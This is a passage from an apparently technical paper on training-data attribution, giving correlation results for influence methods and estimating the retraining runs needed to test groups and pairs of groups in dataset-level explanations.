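|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.845 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

These correlations are good for such small changes to the training data, although they are lower for the larger models. Fixing the seed largely removes the noise that Vary and colleagues describe. But each test removes only one sequence, so the correlations are not linear datamodeling scores and are weak evidence about groups. If two sequences were duplicates, removing either one might change nothing. A method that gave both a score of 0 would then pass the test but miss the effect of removing them together.

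### Testing the groups in an explanation

A dataset-level explanation has few enough groups to test each one by retraining if training the model takes little compute. With 20 groups and five runs each, leaving out one group at a time takes 105 training runs, including five on the full data. Removing random sets of examples of the same sizes as the groups would show how much of each effect comes from having less data. These tests require the training data and the training procedure, so an outsider who can only query f can't run them.

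Testing all 190 pairs of groups for redundancy would take another 950 runs. If the groups come from a tree like MAME's, removing only the tree's merged groups takes fewer runs. A tree that joins 20 groups two at a time has 18 merged groups below the root, which would take 90 additional runs instead of 950. This would find duplicates that the tree places together but miss those in distant branches.
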